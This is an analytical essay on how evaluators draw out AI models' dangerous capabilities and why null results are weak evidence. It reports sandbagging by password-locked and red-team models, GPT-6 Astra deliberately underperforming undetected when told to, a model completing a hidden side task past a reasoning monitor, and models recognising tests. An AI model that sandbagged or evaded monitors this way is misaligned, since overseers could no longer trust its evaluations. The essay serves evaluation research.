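METR suggests that a third party read the transcripts and confirm that each recorded failure has an explanation. It also lists warning signs, such as success rates that are not near 100% on the easiest tasks or do not fall towards zero on the hardest. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra, which did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, would therefore need explaining. Evaluators' decisions to exclude or repeat runs should never lower the total score. Finally, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

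When METR published this method, it had not used it for a full evaluation, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The examples date from the time of GPT-4, but harness problems have continued since then.

### How far first measurements have fallen short

In 2024, Google's Project Naptime gave models a debugger and other tools that human security researchers use, and reran two tests from CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta. It raised the best published score from 5% to 100% on one test and from 24% to 76% on the other. On InterCode-CTF, a collection of student-level hacking puzzles, scores rose from 40% to 92% after five weeks of elicitation work.

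Gaps of this size still occur. On one game in ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once its harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

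ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with a harness that kept the model's reasoning, at $19,000. The better harness was also cheaper, so a bigger budget would have been the wrong fix. Outsiders have found similar gains. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, raised the score of Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95% with its own harness.

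These puzzles aren't dangerous, and a standard harness helps compare models on equal terms. But an evaluator who saw every leading model stop at the first level could easily have concluded that the game was beyond them all. The models all failed for the same reason, so testing more of them in the same way would have added little evidence. As *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, puts it, a capability claim with no account of the elicitation is really a claim about "a testing configuration".

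Extra elicitation effort does not always raise a low score much. In the cyber work on gpt-oss, for example, several methods barely helped. People publicise an effort that triples a score more readily than one that changes nothing, so the famous cases overstate the usual gain. No one has a good estimate of how often extra effort makes a large difference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless describes most AI risk evaluations as biased towards underestimating worst-case risks, and repeats the 2025 edition's judgement that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

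### Turning failures into an argument

A set of failed tests can help show that a model is safe to release only if someone connects the tests to the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for doing this in cybersecurity. It starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into smaller claims until each is specific enough for evidence to support it.

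In one branch, which covers familiar kinds of attack, the developer lists combinations of attacker, method and target. In the worked example, the developer must show that the model cannot raise a technical person with no security training to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding or exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. Two sets of capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges serve as proxies for these tasks, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. Each set has a pass mark based on what people at different skill levels can do.

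| Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer has considered the attacks that matter | Risk analysis and work by outside authorities | Governments keep some methods secret |
| Monitoring will catch new kinds of attack in time | Monitoring after release, with plans to revise the argument or withdraw the model | Harm may come too fast, or the developer may resist withdrawal |
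| The tasks and pass marks represent real attacks | Expert opinion and trials with people of known skill | Evaluators may pick tasks the model does badly on, or miss how skills combine |
| The model stayed below the pass marks | Test results and independent review | The test may contain errors |
| The evaluators tried hard enough | Transcripts, elicitation records, fine-tuning and checks of public leaderboards | Attackers may have better data or unpublished techniques |
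| The model did not hold back | Fine-tuning on examples of success | The training may not bring out the ability |

The template saves work by testing the easiest ways of causing harm first. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the model can't help with those, it is unlikely to be a serious concern for the others. This assumes that models find tasks hard in roughly the same order as people do, which the Irregular results give some reason to doubt. A model could fail a beginner's exercise because of an awkward tool and still be good at one valuable step of an advanced attack.

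Several claims that a list is complete are unsupported. For example, Goemans and colleagues assume that insufficient effort and sandbagging are the only important reasons a test might understate a model's ability. They also considered sandbagging very unlikely in 2024 models, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to.

When elicitation might fall short, the template relies mainly on a cautious threshold, set low enough that a later improvement would not make the model dangerous. *Safety Cases* (2024) likewise says that inability arguments need a large margin of safety, because people will keep building better harnesses after release. It also rates these arguments as weak for more advanced systems, since an AI that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

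It is hard to say how large a margin should be. AISI estimates that elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times the training compute would, which suggests that the margin may have to cover a whole generation of models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls the right amount of elicitation an open question and acknowledges that an attacker may put in much more effort than the developer did.

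### What the EU's code requires

European regulators have nevertheless had to set a standard. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the small number of companies whose models fall under the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025) explains that these companies may follow the Code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

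The Code, as published on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, commits signatories to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". They must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in each risk scenario, and the tools its legitimate users will have. They must also minimise the risk that evaluators fail to bring out an ability or are deceived by the model.

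Under the Code, evaluation teams should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, and, where appropriate, to the model's internal workings and written reasoning. They need enough engineering support to find bugs and refusals that would artificially lower scores. Signatories must bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or an early search for such evaluators finds none.

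The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods. Five people working eight-hour days would put in 800 hours over that period. Under the wide spread of beliefs used earlier, with an average of one find per 2,000 hours, a search of that length would miss an existing ability about 75% of the time. A null result would therefore lower the probability that the model has the ability only from 30% to 24%. These numbers are illustrative, but a team that starts with little idea of how hard the ability is to find can meet the Code's example and still leave most of the doubt in place.

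Outsiders also have difficulty checking whether elicitation is "state of the art". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 75% for tying its elicitation effort to attackers' resources, but called for details of the resources it had assumed and the computing power it had spent on fine-tuning. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' published accounts with the Code's requirements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described some of their methods, but the comparison found no mention of methods for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. These five may have done work that they did not publish, but outsiders can give little weight to a null result when the developer has not described its search.

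### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Mythos 5 crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns new chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5 does not cross the threshold, but calls this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

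The strongest opposing evidence came from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imagined crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

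If the ranking were pure chance, generalists would take the top two places one time in five, so the result does not show that generalists with Mythos 5 are better than specialists. It is modest evidence that the specialists had no large advantage left, which is closer to what the threshold is about. But all six teams used the model, so the exercise cannot show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

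Other tests also suggested that Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold. It matched the best of 57 people from the top of the American job market at designing RNA sequences and predicting their behaviour. Several experts who probed the model said it had done work they would otherwise have sought from a specialist consultant.

Against this, Anthropic put most weight on two weaknesses. Mythos 5 rarely came up with ideas that reviewers considered new, and it showed poor strategic judgement, carrying out plans even after noticing flaws in them. In a separate trial, five teams used it to develop catastrophic biological scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test the designs in a laboratory, so it did not know whether they would work.

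Some of these weaknesses may be failures of elicitation. Anthropic expects that a better harness and better prompts would reduce the invented citations and how often the model loses track of constraints in long sessions. The lack of new ideas matters more to the conclusion. The chemistry testers reported that the model had difficulty going beyond the published literature "without specialized prompting", so it is unclear how much of this weakness would remain after months of work on the prompts.

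Anthropic also argued that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes expertise in both language models and the relevant science. This is a good reason to expect less from amateurs, but a weaker reason to expect less from the well-resourced teams that the CB-2 threshold concerns, because they could hire people with that expertise.

A smaller doubt is that much of the expert testing used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model. Anthropic expected its performance to be broadly similar to the final model's but did not directly compare the two. The helpful-only version also sometimes considered refusing or underperforming, though Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect the conclusions.

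The testers found a great deal of ability, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy was a null result. Anthropic had to decide whether that ability was enough to replace a world-leading specialist. A higher detection probability would not settle that, because people who see the same evidence can still disagree about what the threshold means. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether chemical and biological evaluations overestimate or underestimate risk, partly because they usually test single tools, whereas real projects might combine several.

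As well as making this judgement, Anthropic added safeguards that restrict advanced biology in Fable 5, the public version of the model, and limited the less protected version to vetted users. These precautions reduce the harm a wrong judgement could do, except if someone steals the weights. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting the unprotected model that way.

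### Privileged access and an interest in the answer

An internal search can provide much stronger evidence that a closed model lacks an ability than anything the public could produce. Outsiders can't remove the model's refusals or check whether a few weeks of training would bring the ability out. Internal teams also know the model's quirks. For example, OpenAI could fix its ARC-AGI-3 result quickly because it knew its models' usual settings.

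OpenAI had a reason to investigate GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, since it believed the model was better than that and stood to gain good publicity from a higher score. But a low score on a test of weapons knowledge is convenient for a company that wants to release the model, and its staff may spend less time asking what went wrong even if they are entirely honest. Goemans and colleagues list commercial pressure on the choice of tasks as a weakness of their own template. At Anthropic, specialists write up the findings and colleagues comment on them, but the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

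These searches often involve few people. Anthropic's trial of new chemical agents compared seven chemists who had the model with three who had only the internet. In groups that small, one unusually skilled participant can change the result, and a technique that only one expert in a hundred would think of will probably not come up.

Everyday use involves far more people, but they are not searching for the ability. When Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace its researchers, it relied mainly on their experience of working with the model, and published examples of failure from a sample of 886 uses. The most common type of failure it described was stating an unchecked guess as fact, which the model did in 41 of the uses. A harness that forced the model to check its guesses might remove many of these errors, so under METR's procedure someone would have to try that before counting them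 as limits of the model's ability. METR tested Mythos 5 separately, and its results were consistent with Anthropic's conclusion.

Shah and colleagues recommend keeping the people who attack a system's safeguards separate from those who build them, to reduce shared blind spots. They suggest using either another internal team or outside partners. The same reasoning applies to claims that a model cannot do something. A separate internal team removes some shared assumptions but still works for the company that wants to release the model. An outside team is more independent, but it only adds much if its access is comparable to an internal team's and it does not just reuse the developer's harness.

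METR proposes checking the evaluators' final declaration afterwards by having another team try to improve substantially on their result and by watching what the model later turns out to do. If a developer published those checks for each release, outsiders could see how often its searches had missed something easy.

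## Testing the search with planted abilities

Before deciding whether to release a model, a developer can test its search by hiding an ability in a model, giving that model to searchers who don't know what is hidden, and counting how often they find it. Medical laboratories similarly run a virus test on a sample they know contains the virus, called a positive control. If the test misses the virus there, the laboratory can't trust the test's negative results on other samples.

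The share of planted abilities that searchers find directly estimates the detection probability, but the estimate is rough unless many abilities are planted. If a team finds 8 out of 10, the best estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%. If the team then finds nothing in a new model, a 30% probability that the model has the ability falls to 8% using the best estimate, or to between 1% and 19% using the ends of the interval. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of planted abilities, a team would have to find 59 out of 59.

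### Hiding an ability behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) developed a way to plant abilities. They trained a model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the training hid the ability rather than destroying it.

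The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. In coding and mathematics, training the locked model on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a full solution. When the training answers came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the hidden level, however many answers the researchers used. That is a problem when testing for dangerous abilities that exceed human skill, because nobody can write good examples of them.

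The alternative is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers to the problems it attempts. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining errors in code. It did much worse in mathematics when the locked model imitated a model so weak that there were few correct answers to reward.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, used circuit-breaking to build a model that was harder to unlock. This technique disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing. Good prompts still recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on coding tasks. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, summarise the study as finding that fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective. A team that only used prompts could have done well on the multiple-choice control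 and still had almost no chance of finding the hidden coding ability. Testers therefore have to measure the detection probability separately for each kind of task.

### The UK auditing game

These experiments tested methods, whereas AISI, with colleagues from the research group FAR.AI and from Anthropic, tested a team of people. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes their game, in which a red team of three or four people prepared five models and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging. It followed an earlier game at Anthropic, described in Marks, Treutlein and colleagues' *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which investigators looked for a planted goal.

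The red team had trained two of the five models to hide abilities. It trained Cedar to imitate a smaller model on most tasks, and Oak to do so only on hacking puzzles. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages halfway through an answer, to attract suspicion.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. These were its stated probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

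| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

To classify a model correctly under the rules, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger and 50% or less for a harmless model. It classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The rules probably led the team to exaggerate its confidence. After the first phase, it reported that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It was almost certain that Yew was sandbagging, although Yew was a copy of the small model the team had received as a trustworthy reference. The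 team expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better.

This is a poor score for detecting sandbagging, but an inability claim depends on whether the search brings out the ability. Training did much better by that measure: training on a single correct answer to a task brought out Cedar's hidden performance on it. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking puzzles, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

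Training recovered the ability both times, but two successes in two attempts are compatible with a detection probability as low as 22%. Both sandbaggers also came from the same original model, and the researchers knew what Oak was hiding when they trained it.

Training raised Oak's score by more than the 13 points it gained when given its password, so some of the improvement went beyond what the red team had hidden. Training also raised some harmless models' scores by about 10 points. This made sandbagging hard to diagnose, but it matters less for a claim that a model cannot do something. If training brings out the ability, the claim is false whether or not the model was hiding that ability.

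Other kinds of training did worse. Training the models not to refuse revealed none of the hidden abilities in either sandbagger, so using a helpful-only model does not protect against this kind of sandbagging. Training on a different task helped with Cedar but not with Oak, which sandbagged on only one kind of task. If a model sandbags selectively, evaluators may need to train it on correct examples of the task they are worried about.

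### Why more searchers may not help

If a model underperforms whenever it appears to be under test, everyone who tests it with ordinary prompts gets the same weak answers. A thousand contestants may then find no more than ten would, as with a faulty harness.

A sandbagging model can be harder to notice than a faulty harness. A broken tool usually causes failures on easy tasks as well as hard ones, which is one of METR's warning signs. Cedar's results looked like those of an ordinary weaker model, because the red team had trained it to copy one. Oak performed normally outside the hacking puzzles, so its results elsewhere would have falsely reassured an evaluator.

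More searchers can help if they vary whatever triggers the underperformance. Oak sandbagged when the list of available tools was indented with the usual four spaces and performed well when the list was indented with two. A contestant with an unusual harness could have discovered this by accident. But if the trigger is any sign of being in a test, a contest with published tasks and a scoring system could cause the model to underperform for every contestant.

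Searchers who can change the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it, are less likely to fail for the same reason as those who only prompt it. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) proposed disturbing the model with random noise instead. After the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues tried a related method and thought that, with great effort, it might have come close to the results of training, though with more false alarms. Fine-tuning and noise injection both require access that contestants usually lack. Even with that access, reinforcement learning can fail. Jang and colleagues built models that resisted it, although training on good examples quickly recovered their abilities.

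### What developers have found in their own models

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in 2,440 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of Mythos 5, 1,700 of them from a helpful-only version. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, graded them all, and a researcher reviewed the nine it scored as most suspicious. In six, the helpful-only version considered refusing but went ahead. In two, it said it intended to hold back on a harmful part of a biology task, and in the last, the model decided not to cheat on a benchmark. Anthropic found no concerning sandbagging in the final model, but only 740 of the transcripts came from that model. None of the tests reviewed was critical to Anthropic's decisions about risk thresholds.

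This check can find only what shows in the text, and the blue team had found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts. Some evidence suggests that Mythos 5 would have been easier to catch. When Anthropic told it to carry out a harmful side task in secret, a monitor that could read its reasoning caught it nearly every time. After Anthropic searched for a prompt that would make the model stealthier, the model completed the side task unnoticed in 9.2% of attempts. These tests are a partial positive control for reading transcripts, but they cover hidden actions, and a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer may leave fewer traces.

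OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more direct test for underperformance, in which OpenAI told the model to sandbag (deliberately perform worse) and checked whether monitors detected it. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged questions, compared with nearly 100% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On a software-engineering test, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

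This shows that Astra can sandbag covertly when told to, but it is weak evidence that Astra does so unprompted. In the WMDP test, Astra did not hide its sandbagging when told only that a monitor was reading its reasoning. But in a separate hacking test, a similar warning led it to write much less reasoning, which made it harder to catch. The news site Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like. His concern is informed, but the quotation gives no evidence for it.

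Astra also often recognises when it is being tested, which a model would need to do to sandbag only on tests. Apollo Research found that at the highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 50.6% of samples. Apollo had only three days for its tests and did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

Covert sandbagging could make OpenAI wrong to judge that Astra falls short of "Critical" in biology and of "High" in AI self-improvement. It does not weaken the evidence for Astra's "Critical" rating in cyber capability, which rests on abilities the model has shown. Because the monitors are unreliable here, fine-tuning on the relevant tasks would be a more useful check. OpenAI says that it used prompting and scaffolding in its capability tests where relevant, and that further prompting or fine-tuning could bring out more capability.

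### Whether planted abilities resemble natural ones

A search's success at finding planted abilities is useful evidence only if natural abilities are about as easy to find. How the two compare probably depends on the search method.

Planted abilities may be harder to find by prompting and reading transcripts. AISI's red team set out to defeat these methods, and it trained Cedar directly to underperform, so Cedar did not need to reason about its strategy where the blue team could read it. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might reveal its strategy in its reasoning. It might also adapt when evaluators tried to bring out the ability, which Cedar could not do.

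Fine-tuning probably recovers planted abilities more easily than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained most of their models to do the tasks well in the same process that locked them, which may have made the strong performance easier to recover than a natural ability would be. They also added the locks with fairly light training on top of a finished model. In an experiment with very small models, those locked from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock.

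If fine-tuning fails to recover a planted ability, evaluators should seriously doubt its null results, but success should reassure them only modestly. Recovering a well-hidden ability through prompting is more reassuring than recovering it through fine-tuning, and failing to recover it is less reason for doubt.

Some researchers have tested search methods without planting an ability. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models that their developers had trained to censor political topics. The models usually gave false or evasive answers about events such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answered correctly, which showed that they had the knowledge. On 90 such questions, several prompting methods and fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty produced more truthful answers, though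 no method removed all the false ones.

One family of prompting methods had also worked best in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of planted secrets. This is encouraging evidence that results carry over, but it concerns facts rather than the ability to complete long tasks. The researchers also chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully. Any test that uses natural cases has this bias, because it can include only hidden knowledge that someone has already found.

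A more basic problem is that planted tests mostly measure whether searchers can undo suppression. Many known misses had a different cause. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, came from a harness that discarded its earlier reasoning, rather than from suppression. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that password-locked models may provide little evidence about what tools or extensive further training could add. A team could find every locked ability and still miss one that requires a better harness.

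Developers can use positive controls for harnesses too. They could take a task that a model is known to complete with good tools, give a new team the model without those tools, and see whether the team builds tools that work. Positive controls could also test the training of OpenAI's gpt-oss, which barely raised the model's hacking scores. Developers could suppress some of the hacking ability in a copy of the model and repeat the same training on it. If the training failed to restore the known score, the original null result would deserve much less weight. If it succeeded, the training could at least undo suppression, but that would not show that it could develop skills beyond those gpt-oss had already shown.

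Searchers in planted tests also usually know that something may be hidden. AISI's blue team knew that some models might be sandbagging, so it had a reason to keep looking after an unremarkable result. An evaluator who expects a model to be incapable may stop sooner and so find less than they would in a test.

### Planted targets in public contests

Organisers of at least two public contests have planted triggers for unusual behaviour in models, rather than abilities. In *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe a contest with $7,000 in prizes and five models, each with a secret phrase that switched off its safety training. Among 12 valid entries, one contestant found one phrase exactly and a second phrase except for its last character. Another team found a phrase that worked better than the planted one and had nothing in common with it, so a search for known flaws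 can also turn up unknown ones.

The two best teams narrowed their search by comparing the five models with one another, which worked because all five came from the same original model. Someone looking for a natural flaw in a single model could not make this comparison, so the contest probably overstates how easily the public would find such a flaw.

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street launched a harder contest. According to a participant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, entrants received the complete weights of three large models, access to their internal activity and a smaller model for practice. Jane Street's results, as reported by another participant in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, were that about 15 people solved the practice model and three fully solved one of the large ones, but nobody fully solved the other two. The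 puzzles were deliberately difficult, so the results are a poor guide to how often contestants would find a natural ability. But they show that a public search can miss something known to be there, even with unusually good access.

No public contest seems to have planted an ability in a model and measured how often contestants got the model to show it. To run one, organisers could train some models to show a harmless skill, such as playing an invented game, only when given a password, and leave other models unchanged. Contestants would compete for the best scores without knowing which models had a hidden skill. The organisers would use the passwords to confirm what each model could do, and record how many hours contestants worked before finding each hidden skill.

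The share of planted skills that contestants find would estimate the contest's probability of detecting that kind of ability. The time taken to find each one would show how widely the skills vary in difficulty, which evaluators currently have to guess when they convert hours of searching into a probability. If nearly all contestants missed the same skills, adding more contestants would help little. Giving the same models to an internal team would show whether the public finds abilities that the developer's own staff miss.

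## Open contests to get the most out of a model

Even without planted abilities, a contest can show how much individual searchers miss, because one entrant may solve a task that another failed. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous abilities in AI systems, ran two such contests in March 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes both.

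### Palisade's two contests

Palisade held the first contest, AI vs. Humans, with Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions. The contest had 20 capture-the-flag challenges, a 48-hour limit and $7,500 in prizes. Of the 403 teams that registered, nearly all of them human, 158 solved at least one challenge. The AI agents had to work on their own. To make entry easy for them, the organisers used only code-breaking and reverse-engineering puzzles (working out what a program does without its source code), which an agent could solve without connecting to another machine.

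The organisers wanted AI to solve about half the challenges, and set the difficulty by how their own agent, React&Plan, had done on older puzzles. Four of the seven agents solved 19. A week later, Palisade ran an AI track at Cyber Apocalypse, an annual Hack The Box contest with more than 8,000 human teams, where the results were very different:

| Agent | Who ran it | AI vs. Humans (20 challenges) | Cyber Apocalypse (62 challenges) |
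| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAI | A security startup | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | An AI lab | 19 | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | An individual | 19 | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | An individual | 14 | Did not enter |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |
| Aider | Palisade | Did not enter | 3 |

React&Plan solved 14 challenges in the first contest rather than the expected 10, so the result was surprising partly because the organisers had misjudged the difficulty. Better agents solved five more. But one of those agents was Palisade's own, an off-the-shelf copy of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with a prompt for this kind of puzzle. Petrov and Volkov take the result as a sign of the power of crowdsourcing, but it is at least as good an argument for having a single team try a second harness.

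Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence for the value of outsiders. About two-thirds of its challenges required the agent to interact with external machines, and Palisade had not designed its harness to do that. If only Palisade had entered, the best result would have been 8% of the challenges solved, but CAI solved 32%.

Even CAI's score probably understates its ability. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues at Alias Robotics, who developed CAI, report that they stopped it after three hours, when it was in 22nd place. It finished 859th because the human teams kept going. So when Petrov and Volkov found that the best AI beat about 90% of the teams, they were comparing three hours of AI work with several days of human work. Their estimate from this contest that AI could solve half of the challenges that take a typical participant an hour is probably too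 low for the same reason.

### How much one team may miss

The spread between entrants gives a rough estimate of the detection probability. Anthropic, which entered its model Claude in the first contest, reports that every AI team failed the same challenge, so the four best agents solved the same 19. React&Plan solved 74% of those 19, and the average over all seven agents was 92%. If these rates held for a similar challenge, a failure by React&Plan would lower the probability that AI could solve it from, say, 30% to 10%, and a failure by an average agent would lower it from 30% to 3%.

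At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 20 challenges, so at least that many were possible for an AI agent. Palisade's Claude Code agent solved five, at most a quarter of the possible ones. If it failed on a similar challenge, that would lower a 30% probability that an AI agent could solve the challenge only to about 24%. Yet a week earlier it had solved everything that any AI agent could. An evaluator who measured a harness's detection probability on one kind of task and assumed it was the same for another could therefore be badly wrong.

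These estimates are also too generous, because a challenge is known to be possible only if some entrant solved it, and the spread does not measure what every entrant missed. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), which counts eight AI teams rather than seven, reports that 19 human teams solved the challenge that no agent solved. It suggests that the agents may have needed to inspect a program's memory while it was running, or to unscramble heavily disguised code, but Hack The Box had not confirmed either explanation. The lack of a tool for inspecting memory would be a fault in the harness, whereas trouble with disguised code might be a limit of the models.

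There were also very few outside entrants. If one team in 20 would think of the method a challenge needs, five independent teams would have only a 23% chance of including such a team, while 120 teams would almost certainly include one.

Contestants also chose their own models, so a high score may reflect a better model, a better harness or both. The results can still show what AI systems in general can do, but they are hard to use in an inability claim about a particular model. The puzzles also weren't dangerous in themselves. Professional players told the organisers that they solved the puzzles quickly because they knew the standard techniques. An agent that solves such puzzles has useful hacking skills, but it may still be unable to break into a defended company.

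### Who came and how hard they worked

Palisade invited nine startups that build AI for offensive security because it expected they would want to advertise that their agents beat most humans. None accepted, and most did not reply. Petrov and Volkov guess that these companies either have particular customers and don't need public proof, or already have credibility from their rankings in bug bounty programmes. One of the three invited research groups took part, as did one of the two invited AI labs. Three individuals and one startup, the maker of CAI, contacted Palisade without an invitation.

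The organisers could not predict who would enter, and several of the best-equipped groups stayed away. The startup that did enter had a product to sell, and it also had a complaint about the major AI developers. In *CAI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) accuse them of playing down their models' security capabilities. The team won $750 after spending about 500 hours developing the harness, or $1.50 an hour, so the prize can hardly have been the reason for the work.

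The individual who entered as Imperturbable also solved 19 challenges, in 17 hours. Much of that time was spent adjusting prompts, for example to stop the model from guessing the answer and to make it inspect the task before choosing a strategy. The extra 483 hours spent on CAI may still have made it a better agent, but this contest couldn't show that, because it had only 20 challenges and no agent solved one of them. Imperturbable did not enter the harder contest. Imperturbable had also started from Claude Code and EnIGMA, which other people had spent much longer building.

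Some entrants also didn't give the contest their full attention. Anthropic started Claude 32 minutes late because the researcher responsible was moving into a new flat. Claude finished 30th, the position Petrov and Volkov give for FCT, and Anthropic calculates that it would have finished 22nd if it had started on time. The delay didn't affect how many challenges Claude solved, but a contestant can easily fail for reasons like this that no one outside the team hears about.

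Anthropic also entered Claude in two much harder human contests in April 2025, PlaidCTF and the qualifier for DEF CON's contest, and it solved no challenges in either. About 70% of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none. These results are useful evidence about the Claude models of the time in Anthropic's set-up, but with only one entrant, there are no other results to compare to judge how much that set-up missed. In an easier contest for high-school students, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher copied challenges into an ordinary chat window, and did far better with access to a computer with security tools.

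### Contests with more entrants

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 attracted many more AI teams. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that 120 AI teams attempted at least one of the 36 challenges and 87 solved at least one. Those 87 solved about ten each on average (27%). The best team solved 32, and three challenges were not solved by any AI team.

All the AI teams together solved 33 of the 36 challenges, only one more than the best AI team alone, while the best human team solved all 36. A developer that could have picked the best AI team in advance would have gained little from inviting the rest, but one that hired an average team would have missed two-thirds of what was possible. Many of the weaker teams probably gave up early, so the average reflects casual entrants more than careful evaluators.

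*Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes in detail how one fifth-place entrant tried different models and harnesses. The entrant began with a free model, which solved eight challenges. Stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved ten more in the same harness, and Sonnet 4.5 then solved another eight in two other harnesses. On the last day, OpenAI's coding agent Codex solved four more, two of them rated Hard.

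The harnesses do not account for all of the gains, since each stage also gave the agents more attempts, and 0ca encouraged them to try something new when they gave up. But the order matters, because those four challenges would have counted as failures if the contest had ended a day earlier. 0ca had not expected language models to solve Hard challenges and wanted to save money, and later wrote that this had been too cautious. A contestant who believes a task is impossible has good reason to spend time elsewhere, so the tasks that most need a thorough search may get the least effort.

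Contests in 2026 differ in how much they can show about a model. In Hack The Box's Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Humans and agents worked on the same teams, so the rankings do not measure what the agents could have done alone.

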